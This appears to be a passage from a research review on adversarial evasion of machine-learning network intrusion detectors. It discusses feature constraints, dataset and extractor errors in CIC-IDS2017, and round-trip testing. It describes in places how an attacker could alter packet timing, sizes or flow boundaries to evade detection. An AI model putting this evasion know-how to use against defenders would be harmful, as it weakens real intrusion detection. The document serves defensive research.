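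Privacy research offers more direct evidence that a client can deliberately shape backward traffic. An eavesdropper can often recognise a website from the size and timing of encrypted packets, and some defences disguise this pattern. *Maybenot* (2023) describes QCSD, a defence by Smith and colleagues that runs only on the user's machine. It uses features of the web protocols QUIC and HTTP/3 to make the server pad and delay its traffic, so servers that support these protocols need no modification. The control is imperfect, because the client has to send extra messages and cannot easily make the server follow an exact pattern. *You get PADDING, everybody gets PADDING! You get privacy?* (2022) describes a client-side framework of this kind as limited to users of a VPN, which hides the addresses that would otherwise help an observer pick out the dummy traffic. These defences are designed to protect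 web users, so they don't show that a client's influence over replies would be enough to get an attack past an intrusion detector.

Some simulated attacks treat the two sides differently. In *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Hashemi and Keller (2020) let the attacker delay or split its own packets. When the next packet comes from the victim, the attacker may only insert another packet before it. This leaves the victim's packet unchanged but alters the gap that the detector records before it. Backward features can change even when the victim sends nothing, because a sensor works out direction from addresses. An attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward does this by forging packets with the source and destination reversed.

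### Attackers who run both endpoints

The objection does not apply when the attacker controls both ends of the connection. *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who has infected machines inside an organisation with botnet malware, which takes orders from the attacker's own server. The attacker does not know the detector's features and cannot interact with it, but can slightly increase the duration of the flows and the number of bytes and packets exchanged without disrupting the malware. In the worked example, an attacker who also controlled the server could shorten or lengthen its 500-byte packet.

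What matters is who runs each machine.

| Situation | Forward packets come from | Backward packets come from |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider attacks a company's web server | attacker | victim |
| An infected machine contacts the attacker's server | attacker | attacker |
| An infected machine uploads stolen files to a public storage service | attacker | the service |
| An employee's browser opens a malicious website | victim | attacker |

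In the last case, the attacker does not directly set the forward features, so a rule that lets attackers edit only those features would reverse the roles.

Benchmark datasets contain few conversations in which the attacker runs both ends. After cleaning, Zaro's version of CIC-IDS2017 has 282,293 attack flows, of which 266,778 are denial-of-service attacks and 736 belong to the botnet family. Zaro treats the same 42 features as controllable for every attack family. This is a reasonable approximation for an outsider who floods a server, but too strict for an attacker who runs both the infected machine and its controller.

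An attacker who runs both ends still faces limits. In exfiltration, which means copying data out of an organisation, sending 600 megabytes in ten minutes requires an average of one megabyte per second, however the two programs arrange the packets. A lower rate makes the transfer take longer. If the files go to a public storage service instead of the attacker's own server, the service sends the replies, so the attacker again controls only one side.

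A position inside the network also doesn't give an attacker control over the other machines there. When an infected laptop attacks an internal file server, the server still produces its own replies. The attacker's position does affect which sensors see the traffic. Hashemi and Keller assume that the detector receives a copy of all packets at the network's entrances, but a connection between two internal machines may never pass through one. Knowledge of the detector is also separate from control over the traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy consider attackers who use infected machines for exfiltration or sabotage the most constrained, because they know almost nothing about the detector. Yet if the infected machine reports to a server that the attacker also runs, the attacker has more control over the flow features than an outsider who knows the whole model.

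### The path changes what the sensor records

Even an attacker who runs both machines rarely controls the network between them. The sensor records the time at which a packet passes it, which differs from the time at which the sender released it. If sᵢ is the time at which packet i leaves the sender and dᵢ is its delay on the way to the sensor, the recorded gap between two packets is

(sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) + (dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ).

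Delay on the way to the sensor changes the recorded gap between two packets only if it differs between them. In the worked example, the client sends its last two packets one second apart. If the earlier one took 20 milliseconds to reach the sensor and the later one took 50, the sensor would record a gap of 1.03 seconds.

When a packet is lost, TCP sends it again, and the effect on the sensor's measurements depends on where the loss happened. If the packet was lost before reaching the sensor, the sensor records only the second copy, which arrives late. If it was lost after passing the sensor, the sensor records both copies. Suppose the client's 140-byte packet is lost between the sensor and the server. An extractor that counts both copies would report 540 forward bytes instead of 400. If the flow still lasted two seconds, the byte rate would rise from 600 to 670 bytes per second, even though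 the client's program had sent nothing new.

Some datasets include features that measure the path more directly. UNSW-NB15 records TCP connection set-up time, the variation in packet timing, the number of packets lost or resent, and the time-to-live value, which drops by one at each router. As with the longest packet, an attacker can increase the set-up time but not reduce it. The client can wait before it acknowledges the server's answer, but it cannot make packets cross the network faster.

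An attacker can also imitate a bad connection. *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations* (2018) altered attack traffic with delay, loss, corruption, duplication and reordering, losing up to a quarter of packets in one setting, and tested it on classifiers trained only on legitimate traffic and unaltered attacks. Ordinary links cause similar disturbances, which makes a precisely calculated change unreliable. In the earlier table, the client raised the byte rate to 680 by sending its last packet 0.235 seconds sooner. If that packet then took 30 milliseconds longer than usual to reach the sensor, the recorded rate would be about 669, and a detector that classified the flow as benign only at 680 or above would still raise an alert.

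## Flow features cannot be changed one at a time

An attacker cannot set flow features one by one, because they are all computed from the same packets. This would be true even if the attacker controlled both machines and the network's delays were perfectly steady. FGSM and PGD change each feature separately, so the resulting record may contain inconsistent values.

### How features depend on each other

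Some features follow from others by definition. An equation that links them in this way is a feature identity. If the flow in the worked example has N packets, F forward bytes, B backward bytes and a duration of D seconds, its identities are

bytes per second = (F + B) / D,

packets per second = N / D,

mean packet length = (F + B) / N,

mean gap = D / (N − 1).

The last identity holds because the six gaps between seven packets add up to the whole duration. F, B, N, D and the length of the longest packet determine all eight features. An attack that changes the eight features independently will therefore almost always break an identity, however small the changes are.

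Suppose an attack lowers the byte rate from 600 to 450 bytes per second and leaves the other features in the row unchanged. Like the earlier row with 680 bytes per second, this is a row that no traffic could produce. The client could reach 450 bytes per second by stretching the flow to 2.67 seconds, but this would change other features.

| Feature | Original | Byte rate edited alone | Flow stretched |
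|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second | 600 | 450 | 450 |
| Total bytes | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Duration (s) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Packets per second | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.63 |
| Mean gap (s) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.444 |

The client could also keep the two-second duration, but it could then send only 100 bytes in total instead of 400.

Other features must stay in order. The mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and so must the mean gap between packets. A part also cannot exceed its whole, so Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, cap retransmitted bytes at total bytes. Sorting the values restores their order but may leave an identity broken. If an attack raises the mean length of the client's four packets to 150 bytes while the longest stays at 140, swapping the two values gives a mean of 140 and a maximum of 150. Four packets with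 a mean of 140 bytes total 560 bytes, but the record still lists 400 forward bytes.

Category rules connect the protocol, the service and the TCP flags. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Beugin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that a UDP flow cannot have TCP flags. It also describes rules for services: SSH (remote access to a computer) goes with TCP, NTP (clock synchronisation) goes with UDP, and DNS (internet name lookup) can use either. The rule about flags is stricter because a UDP header has no field for them, whereas the match between services and protocols is partly a convention that an attacker who runs both endpoints may be able to ignore.

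Some features are linked only because they are computed from the same packets, and no equation gives one from the others. In the stretched flow, the mean gap has to be 0.444 seconds, but the longest gap depends on where the client waits. If the server still answers each request after 0.1 seconds, the client's waits total about 2.37 seconds, split among three gaps. Equal waits would make the longest gap 0.79 seconds, shorter than the original 0.9, while a single long wait could bring it close to 2.37. An experimenter who edits the duration in a table can recompute the mean gap, but has to choose packet times to know the longest one.

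### How often published attacks break the rules

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) sorts the faults in adversarial examples into four groups: values outside their range, binary features that are neither 0 nor 1, invalid category membership, and broken semantic relations between features. An experimenter can test for the first two by checking each column alone. The other two require rules about combinations of columns, and the result depends on which rules the experimenter writes. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk et al., 2020) applied several consistency criteria to the output of standard attack algorithms and reported that a large proportion of the examples were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks.

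In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured the share of invalid examples and the effect of removing them. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on NSL-KDD and ran seven attack algorithms against it, starting only from malicious records. The algorithms included FGSM, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a very small change that fools the model, and JSMA, which changes a few influential features. They then used a filter to remove the records that broke its rules.

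Up to 80.3% of the examples were invalid, depending on the attack. C&W produced the fewest invalid examples, while FGSM and PGD were poorly suited to the task because they tend to alter every feature. Removing the invalid examples reduced the attacks' severity by between 52.49% and 99.84% in most cases. The paper gives no formula for severity, but it appears to be the percentage of examples that fool the classifier.

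Grini and colleagues also tested whether the examples fooled other classifiers, including a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional neural network (CNN) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN), which labels a record by its most similar training records. The table gives severity before and after filtering for three of the attacks.

| Classifier | PGD | C&W | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 53.80 → 1.70 | 35.84 → 25.55 | 36.32 → 25.55 |
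| KNN | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.29 → 25.75 | 35.39 → 44.13 |
| CNN | 54.38 → 0.16 | 8.53 → 1.92 | 23.83 → 9.98 |

Filtering nearly eliminated PGD's successes, but C&W and JSMA still fooled the SVM and KNN fairly often. Severity rose for JSMA against KNN. Discarding examples cannot increase the number that fool a classifier, so the percentages after filtering probably refer only to the examples that passed the filter. If so, they don't show how many of the original attack records still had a working evasion.

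The filter also checked less than the paper describes. Grini and colleagues discuss dependencies among durations, byte counts and packet counts, but the algorithm they print only checks binary values, the protocol columns, and whether the service and flag suit TCP. It could pass a record with 1,200 bytes, two seconds and 450 bytes per second, although the rate should be 600, so 80.3% may understate the problem. The figure may also overstate it, because it is unclear whether the algorithm rounds the service columns before testing whether one of them equals 1. If it doesn't, it would discard a record in which an attack had moved that column to 0.99, even though rounding would fix that value.

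Zaro audited attacks on numerical features, using a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017. Zaro trained four detectors: a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before it), a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) and an FT-Transformer (a neural network that learns which features to consider together). The attacks could change only the features that Zaro treats as controllable, within a budget ε on a logarithmic, standardised scale. At ε = 0.2, an attack could multiply a typical feature by about 1.9, and at the largest budget, 0.5, by about 5. The attacks could not change flags or protocols, so most of the faults that Grini and colleagues filtered out could not arise.

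The audit covered eight identities, such as the one for bytes per second. All eight held in every unmodified test flow. This matters because faults in the extractor can break identities in other data. After the attacks, and after Zaro had clipped, rounded and reordered the values, an average of 74% to 93% of the altered flows violated an identity that involved a changed feature. The average is taken over the identities, so the share of flows that broke at least one must be at least as high. Even at the smallest budget, ε = 0.05, the rate was 74% to 81%, as expected, since any independent change can break these equations.

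Some of the audited flows were mixtures of two attacks from different families. Mixing breaks identities even when both original flows are genuine. If we average the worked flow with one that carries 3,000 bytes in ten seconds at 300 bytes per second, we get 2,100 bytes, six seconds and 450 bytes per second, but 2,100 bytes over six seconds is 350 bytes per second. The attack that Atif and Ali use has the same weakness. It moves each malicious record in a straight line towards the average benign record, and an average of many real flows is usually not a possible flow.

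### Discarding invalid examples is different from searching again

Even when a filter discards an impossible record, a similar record that is possible may still evade the detector. Suppose a detector raises an alert whenever the byte rate is 500 or more. An attack changes only the byte rate of the worked flow, to 450. The detector classifies the record as benign, a filter discards it as contradictory, and the experimenter reports no valid evasions. Yet the client could evade this detector by stretching the flow to 2.67 seconds.

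Now suppose the detector also raises an alert when the mean gap exceeds 0.4 seconds. The stretched flow has a mean gap of 0.444 seconds, so the detector catches it. An experimenter who repaired the record only once, after the attack had finished, would again report no evasion. A search that keeps the record consistent at every step can go on to try another change, such as having the client split its 140-byte packet into two 70-byte packets (ignoring the extra header). The flow then has eight packets and a mean gap of 0.381 seconds, and its byte rate is still 450, so the detector misses it.

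Repair also limits how the attack can change features. Recomputing the byte rate from the total bytes and the duration cancels any direct edit to the byte rate. The search can then change the byte rate only by changing the total or the duration, which also changes the other features that depend on them.

Zaro repeated most of the attacks with all eight identities recomputed after every step. One of these attacks, SimBA, changes the modifiable features in random order and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score for "attack". The table shows the percentage of altered attack flows that each detector still caught. The right-hand column gives the lowest detection rate across FGSM, PGD and SimBA at budgets of up to 0.2.

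| Detector | SimBA, ε = 0.5: without → with repair | Worst attack, ε ≤ 0.2: without → with repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8 → 99.7 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| XGBoost | 99.3 → 99.4 | 99.8 → 99.8 |
| 1D-CNN | 18.7 → 20.7 | 90.9 → 94.3 |
| FT-Transformer | 66.7 → 65.6 | 94.6 → 93.2 |

At the largest budget, making the records consistent barely helped the detectors, and none of the four differences in that column was statistically significant over the five runs. The 1D-CNN still missed about four fifths of the attack flows.

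The two tree-based detectors caught almost everything with or without repair, so their results are little help in judging its effect. For the 1D-CNN, detection under SimBA without repair ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% between runs, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected in five runs. At the smaller budgets, repair cut that model's misses from 9.1% to 5.7%, a reduction of more than a third, although the FT-Transformer's misses rose from 5.4% to 6.8%. Zaro did not rerun the search designed for tree models. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an attack can produce mostly contradictory records but lose little strength when forced to avoid the contradictions.

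Zaro's main finding, that detectors do better against altered versions of known attacks than against unfamiliar ones, also held after the records were repaired. With consistent records, the worst-case detection rate was still 23.6 to 70.4 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than the average rate for attack families missing from the training data.

The results of Zaro and of Grini and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies applied the rules at different stages. Grini and colleagues ran a search that ignored the rules and then removed the examples that broke them, which made the attacks much weaker. Zaro built the rules into the search, and the attacks mostly kept their strength. The studies also used different datasets, models and rules. Grini and colleagues mainly checked categories, which Zaro's attacker could not change, while Zaro checked numerical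 identities, which Grini and colleagues' printed filter does not cover. Neither paper reports an experiment in which the attacks on NSL-KDD searched again among records with valid categories.

Filtering can still give a useful lower limit on the share of all the original attack flows that can evade the detector while obeying the rules. Each success that passes the filter shows that such an evasion exists for that flow, and further searching can only add to the count. An exact search that ignored the rules would give an upper limit, provided that repaired records had to stay within the same budget. The true share lies between the two, and a high rate of invalid examples means only that the limits may be far apart.

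When Grini and colleagues used a CNN to generate adversarial examples, FGSM, PGD and two other attacks produced no valid ones. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust under the rules. But the attacks may have fooled the CNN with invalid records because nothing prevented them from doing so. The experiment did not test whether the CNN would withstand an attack that stayed within the rules.

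### How much protection the constraints give

Sheatsley and colleagues tried to learn the rules from data and to make attacks obey them. Their learning method starts with every possible rule of a chosen form and deletes any that a recorded flow breaks. If the records contain SSH over TCP, NTP over UDP, and DNS over both, the remaining rules forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. The method first groups the values of continuous features, such as packet rates, into ranges.

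When an adversarial example broke a learned rule, a solver tried to move it to the nearest permitted values. The solver could change only a limited share of the features, since larger repairs would be more likely to undo the misclassification. The solver often failed on examples from PGD. Sheatsley and colleagues suspected it failed because PGD changes every feature a little, so they designed another attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step.

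They tested white-box attacks on NSL-KDD, reduced to 11 features, and on a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82% of the adversarial examples broke the learned rules, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of model accuracy. They conclude that constrained domains such as networks are naturally more robust than images.

The gain of 34% probably overstates the protection, because the experiment counted an example as correctly classified whenever the solver failed to repair it. A better solver, or a search limited to permitted examples from the start, might have found one that the model still misclassified. Learned rules can also be too strict. If a legitimate combination never occurs in the training data, the method keeps the rule that forbids it. Sheatsley and colleagues reduced this problem by using the most general set of rules their method could learn, which rejects the fewest records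 and so gives the attacker the most freedom.

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, an earlier paper that Sheatsley also co-wrote, reports contrary results. Attacks that satisfied constraints on network data succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks in domains without such constraints. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) cites this line of work as evidence that network constraints do not significantly improve robustness. *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection* (Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith, 2020) gave the attack a larger penalty for altering hard-to-change features, and also reports successful attacks on two benchmark datasets.

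These papers use different rules, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Kumar and colleagues describe the constraints in Teuffenbach and colleagues' work as only partly implemented, and an attack that obeys a short list of rules may fail under a longer one. Constraints seem to weaken attacks designed without them, sometimes greatly, but there is much less evidence that they stop attacks designed to satisfy them.

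Kumar and colleagues identify features that are relatively independent of the rest and change only those, which should disturb fewer relationships between features. But features that vary independently across a dataset may still be calculated from the same packets, so an attacker may be unable to change one in a particular flow without affecting another.

### A consistent record may still have no packets

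A check can only detect violations of the rules it includes. The client in the worked example sends four packets, the shortest 60 bytes long and the longest 140. Suppose an attack raises their mean length to 130 bytes, and a repair step sets the forward total to 4 × 130 = 520 bytes. The mean lies between the minimum and the maximum, and the total equals the mean times the count, so the record passes both an ordering check and an identity check. But no four packets could produce this record. One of them must be 60 bytes long and none can exceed 140, so their total is at most 60 + 3 × 140 = 480 bytes.

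We could add a rule for this case, but more features would bring more relationships to cover. If the mean stays at 100 bytes, the standard deviation of the four lengths (dividing by the number of packets) must lie between 28.3 and 40 bytes. A standard deviation of 10 is impossible, but it would look ordinary in a table and break no ordering rule. Such limits depend on several features at once and tighten as the number of packets falls. They matter most for short flows, where a few packets determine dozens of statistics.

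Zaro acknowledges that enforcing the eight identities does not guarantee a real packet sequence for each flow. Atif and Ali say much the same about their own checks, which keep values non-negative, packet and byte counts whole, and categories fixed. In their experiment, moving attack records a fifth of the way towards the benign average cut XGBoost's F1 score from 0.9966 to 0.6191. The model is therefore sensitive to such shifts, but the checks did not require byte rates to match totals and durations, so it is unclear how many of the altered records any traffic could produce.

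Learned rules can also accept impossible records. A record may resemble the training data in every pair of columns even though no packets could produce all its values together. To show that packets exist for a particular record, an experimenter has to construct them, run the feature extractor on them and compare its output with the record.

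## Errors in the tools that compute flow features

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of CICFlowMeter, the feature extractor used for CIC-IDS2017, and reran it on the dataset's packet captures. They found faults in traffic generation, flow construction, feature extraction and labelling, and rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. An evasion reported on the published feature tables may therefore depend on an error that another extractor would not make.

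### How one connection became three records

The most widespread fault is that CICFlowMeter closed a flow at the first packet with the FIN flag. Each side of a TCP connection sends such a packet when it has no more data to send, and the connection is over only when both have done so.

In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) traced what happened to the remaining packets. Suppose the client in the worked example closes the connection shortly after its last packet.

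| Time (s) | Packet | Sender | Record under CICFlowMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.0 | the original seven packets | both | 1 |
| 2.1 | FIN | client | 1 |
| 2.15 | acknowledgement | server | 2 |
| 2.2 | FIN | server | 2 |
| 2.25 | acknowledgement | client | 3 |

All eleven packets belong to one connection. Record 2 contains two packets with no data, 0.05 seconds apart, so its packet rate is 40 per second, while the rate for the whole connection is 4.9. The server sends the first packet of record 2, so the server's packets count as forward in that record. The client's last acknowledgement stays alone in record 3 until a 120-second timeout, unless a new connection between the same addresses and ports starts first and the tool groups the acknowledgement with it.

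Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices" and found that they made up 25.9% of the dataset. Joining them to their connections cut the records for one password-guessing attack from 7,934 to 3,984, so about half of those records had described only how a connection ended.

A leftover could also reverse the direction of a later flow. After a flow times out, CICFlowMeter gives the next flow between the same endpoints the same source and destination, which keeps the records of a long connection consistent. If the expired flow was a leftover that began with a server's packet, the next connection would probably be recorded in the wrong direction. The dataset's labels depend on which address is the source, so a reversed attack flow could be labeled benign. Reversal also undermines experiments that let an outside attacker edit only forward features, because in a reversed record those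 features describe the victim's packets.

### Other faults and the attempts to correct them

Rosay and colleagues sorted the problems into five classes: duplicated features, miscalculated features, wrong protocol detection, inconsistent endings of TCP flows, and doubtful labels. They counted 34 miscalculated features in the published tables and 23 in a later version of the tool, downloaded in March 2021.

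The later version of the tool dropped the fraction when it divided whole numbers, which affected 11 features. In the worked example, the ratio of download to upload packets is 3/4, but the tool would output 0. It also counted each flow's first packet twice when it computed the mean packet length, which gives (1,200 + 60) / 8 = 157.5 bytes in the example instead of 171.4. It swapped the counts of two flags, SYN, which opens a connection, and PSH, which asks the receiver to pass data on promptly. It also misread some ARP packets, which match network addresses to hardware on a local network, as internet traffic involving the address 8.0.6.4.

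The fixes that Engelen and colleagues listed with their corrected tool include one to the columns for active and idle time. These columns had encoded an absolute timestamp, so a model could have used them to learn when an attack took place.

The labels and attacks were also flawed. The labels relied on addresses and times, so a connection in which the attacker sent no data still counted as an attack. Engelen and colleagues found that the botnet's controller had rejected two out of three connection attempts by infected machines. They also found that the program behind the largest attack class, DoS Hulk, sent the server requests to close each connection, although the attack was supposed to hold connections open.

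They corrected the data in two stages. They first repaired the flows, then moved attack flows without forward data into a separate "attempted" category, which they treated as benign in their tests. The table gives the number of flows and the F1 score of a random forest at each stage.

| Attack | Original | Flows repaired | Empty attacks moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 (0.99) | 159,048 (0.99) | 158,469 (0.99) |
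| Web password guessing | 1,507 (0.77) | 1,365 (0.78) | 151 (0.95) |
| Botnet | 1,956 (0.60) | 2,208 (0.53) | 738 (0.99) |

Repairing the flows hardly improved these scores, and the botnet score fell. Most of the gain came from relabelling. The overall F1 score was 0.99 at every stage, because benign traffic and a few large attacks dominate the average.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) later examined CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* and reported many previously undocumented errors in the attacks, documentation, features and labels. They released a rebuilt dataset and corrected labelling code. The instructions in their *CNS2022 Code* begin with deleting a capture file that contains the previous day's traffic and had produced duplicate flows. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (Lanvin,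 Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) found duplicated packets, packets stored out of order and mislabelled attacks.

*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) reports that between 3.6% and 6.1% of each day's packets were duplicates. It also reports that Lanvin and colleagues' version contains 64,185 port-scan flows (probes for open services) on the Thursday, while the original has no flows labelled as port scans that day.

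Researchers also disagree about when a TCP flow should end. Engelen and colleagues close it after both sides have sent a FIN, or after an RST, the flag that aborts a connection. Rosay and colleagues wrote a new extractor, LycoSTand, which closes the flow at the first FIN or RST and discards the remaining closing packets. Engelen and colleagues' version follows the TCP standard more closely, but Pekar and Jozsa point out that commercial tools commonly stop at the first FIN or RST, so that version may resemble a deployed sensor less. Pekar and Jozsa also found records in the corrected datasets with more than 100 FIN or RST flags, probably because the patched tool keeps updating a finished flow until the flow leaves memory.

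### Consequences for reported evasions

A detector trained on faulty records can learn the faults, and an adversarial attack may exploit them. Engelen and colleagues found that their random forest used the SYN count and the mean length of backward packets to separate leftovers from ordinary flows. It then used features such as the total forward header length to tell one attack's leftovers from another's. These differences came from how each attack program closed its connections. Changing such a feature might make the model misclassify a leftover, but the attack itself would still be in another record.

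In the original dataset, the random forest used RST packets as a sign of botnet traffic because so many botnet connections had failed. After the corrections, the absence of RST packets became an important sign instead. An attack computed on the original data would therefore tend to remove RST flags from a botnet flow, while one computed on the corrected data would tend to add them.

A change computed for one extractor may also not appear in the output of another. For example, an extractor that drops fractions would report a download ratio of 0 for the worked example with or without an extra client packet. Even two correct extractors can disagree if their timeouts differ. *On the Impact of Flow Monitoring Configuration* (Velan and Jirsik, 2020) distinguishes an active timeout, which limits how long a record may last, from an inactive timeout, which ends a record after a period without packets.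 A ten-minute connection becomes ten records with an active timeout of one minute, but only two with an active timeout of five minutes.

This could defeat an evasion. Suppose the client in the worked example waits 90 seconds after the server's last reply before it sends its final packet. Under CICFlowMeter's 120-second timeout, the flow remains one record and its byte rate falls from 600 to about 13 bytes per second. Pekar and Jozsa set NFStream, another extractor, to end a flow after 60 seconds without a packet. With that setting, the first six packets would form a record of 1,100 bytes in 1.1 seconds, so the same delay would raise the byte rate to 1,000 bytes per second instead of lowering it.

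Slow attacks are especially sensitive to this choice. Velan and Jirsik studied Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping many connections open with little traffic. In their Slowloris capture, at least a quarter of the gaps between packets lasted 31 seconds or more. An inactive timeout of 30 seconds, which they describe as usual, would split a connection's record at every one of those gaps, while a slightly longer timeout would keep many connections in a single record. They found that the timeouts strongly affected whether machine learning detected the attack. Mismatches between the sensor's record and events on the network can also help an attacker, although *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) found that the effect depended on the kind of traffic.

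Errors in the data can also lead to wrong rules about which flows are valid. Pekar and Jozsa's counts imply that about half of the original CIC-IDS2017 flows contain at least one negative value, and the affected columns include duration and byte rate. Some of these values may be placeholders for missing measurements. But an experimenter who takes the permitted range of each column from the data could accept a flow with a negative duration.

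Errors in these tools can also cause real flows to be rejected. Six columns that describe bursts of data, for example, were miscalculated and hold a constant value throughout the published tables. A method that learns rules from those tables would require that constant and reject a flow whose bursts had been measured correctly. The double-counted first packet creates a similar problem for feature identities. A real flow of seven packets and 1,200 bytes is listed with a mean of 157.5 bytes, so it fails the check that the mean equals the total divided by the number of packets. Zaro's audit avoided this problem by using a corrected release.

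### Why good scores do not settle the matter

Models often perform well on the original data despite these faults. Pekar and Jozsa trained random forests on five versions of CIC-IDS2017: the original, the corrected versions by Engelen and colleagues and by Lanvin and colleagues, and two they made with NFStream. The models scored highly on all five. Pekar and Jozsa could not confirm the large improvements that the two earlier teams had reported, and they describe the random forest as robust to flaws in the data.

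Rosay and colleagues also found almost no change for random forests but a considerable improvement for simpler models. The table gives accuracy on the original tables and on the dataset they rebuilt with LycoSTand.

| Model | Original (%) | Rebuilt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.90 | 99.96 |
| Nearest neighbours | 99.31 | 99.95 |
| Linear support vector machine | 96.98 | 99.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 88.10 | 96.59 |

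The two weakest models on the original data both separate classes with straight boundaries, so the corrections probably made the classes easier to separate with such boundaries. A random forest can fit much more complicated boundaries, so the errors may have affected it less.

Overall scores also hid a weakness in Pekar and Jozsa's random forest. On Tuesday's traffic, it detected 77.23% of attack flows in the original data, but its accuracy was still 99.29% because only about 3% of that day's flows were attacks. In Engelen and colleagues' corrected version, it detected every attack flow that day. On Thursday, detection was slightly lower in the corrected version than in the original (88.06% against 89.02%), but the corrected version has only 222 attack flows for that day, so a few errors could account for the difference.

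These results are good evidence that a random forest can separate attacks from benign traffic in each version, but weak evidence that the faults are harmless, because each model was trained and tested on data with the same faults. If leftovers help a model during training, they help it again during testing. The experiments also used unaltered traffic, so they did not test whether an evasion carries over between extractors. That would require computing the evasion with one extractor and scoring it with another.

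### The round-trip test

The most direct check is to turn the altered traffic into packets and measure it again. The experimenter writes the packets to a capture file, runs the detector's extractor on it with the same version and timeouts, repeats the preprocessing, and gives the resulting vector to the model. It makes sense to do this with the unaltered traffic first, because any change in its score comes from the pipeline and not the attack.

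A round trip from features to packets and back can expose broken arithmetic identities between features, rounding, and flows that split at a timeout, but it cannot show that the assumed attacker could cause the traffic. An experimenter can write any packets to a file, including replies that the victim would never send. The file also leaves out the varying delays of a real network.

Researchers cannot run this test exactly with the published CIC-IDS2017 tables because, as Rosay and colleagues found, the tables came from an earlier version of the extractor whose source code is not available. Researchers therefore have to extract new tables from the captures and retrain the detector on them. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) also report, in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, that many versions of CICFlowMeter are in circulation, often without documented timeouts, and that researchers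 lack a tool that traces a flow record back to its packets.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) shows what a round trip can reveal. The study used PANDA, an attack framework by Swain and colleagues, on traffic from household smart devices. PANDA turns 235 packets into a square black-and-white image. Each row represents one packet as 235 bits, 32 of which encode the time since the previous packet. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce benign inputs, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The attack uses FGSM to change only the timing bits.

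PANDA was a promising candidate for a realizable attack because its designers made sure that an altered image could be converted back into packets. The altered images clearly shifted the reconstruction error in memory. But when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the traffic as capture files and read it back, the scores returned almost to those of the original malicious traffic. They attribute this to the file format, which requires times in whole microseconds, and to the requirement that timestamps move forward.

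The size of the FGSM step may have contributed. Bunzel and Siwakoti used an ε of 0.5, and every timing bit starts as 0 or 1. After the attack clips the results to the range 0 to 1, each changed bit is 0.5. Rounding it to 0 or 1 either cancels the change or doubles it.

Bunzel and Siwakoti show the result as a plot of reconstruction errors, not as a rate of successful evasions. It covers one attack method and one dataset, so it does not rule out timing attacks in general. A search that rounded the times at every step might find changes that survive the rounding, much as Zaro's attacks remained mostly effective when they repaired the record at each step.

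The round trip also affects how to interpret the results for the defences Bunzel and Siwakoti propose. Their first detector caught 99.7% of altered windows, but they tested it on images in memory, which no sender could transmit unchanged. Their second caught 98.6% in traffic read back from capture files. The files therefore still contained unusual timing, even though the changes had lost most of their effect on the autoencoder.

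## The altered traffic must still carry out the attack

Writing the altered packets to a capture file and extracting features from it shows which features the packets produce. It can't show that the attack still does damage, because a file contains no server to attack. Pierazzi and colleagues require the altered object to do what the original did, but for network traffic, what counts as doing the same thing depends on what the attacker wants. A flood too weak to slow a server and a password-guessing attack that stops after three tries both consist of valid packets, yet a detector that classifies either as benign has arguably made no mistake.

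### What different attacks can give up

The table lists what six common kinds of attack need and what an attacker can usually change without spoiling them.

| Attack | What it needs | What the attacker can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | particular bytes in a particular order | timing, and how packets divide the bytes |
| Flood | enough data or requests per second | content, and which machines send it |
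| Scan for open services | a probe to every address and port of interest | speed and order |
| Password guessing | enough guesses | speed and order |
| Commands to infected machines | orders that eventually arrive | timing and message length |
| Exfiltration | the full volume of stolen data | speed and number of connections |

An exploit depends on its exact content much more than on how its packets are delivered. TCP numbers the bytes, so the receiving machine can put them back in order, discard duplicates and wait for missing ones. The program under attack then reads the same bytes even if the packets arrived late or out of order, as long as the connection doesn't time out. Adding bytes to the message is riskier, because the program reads those too. In *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, Homoliak and colleagues add that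 padding exploits takes time, since the attacker has to adapt each new one. They therefore altered only how the network delivered the attack.

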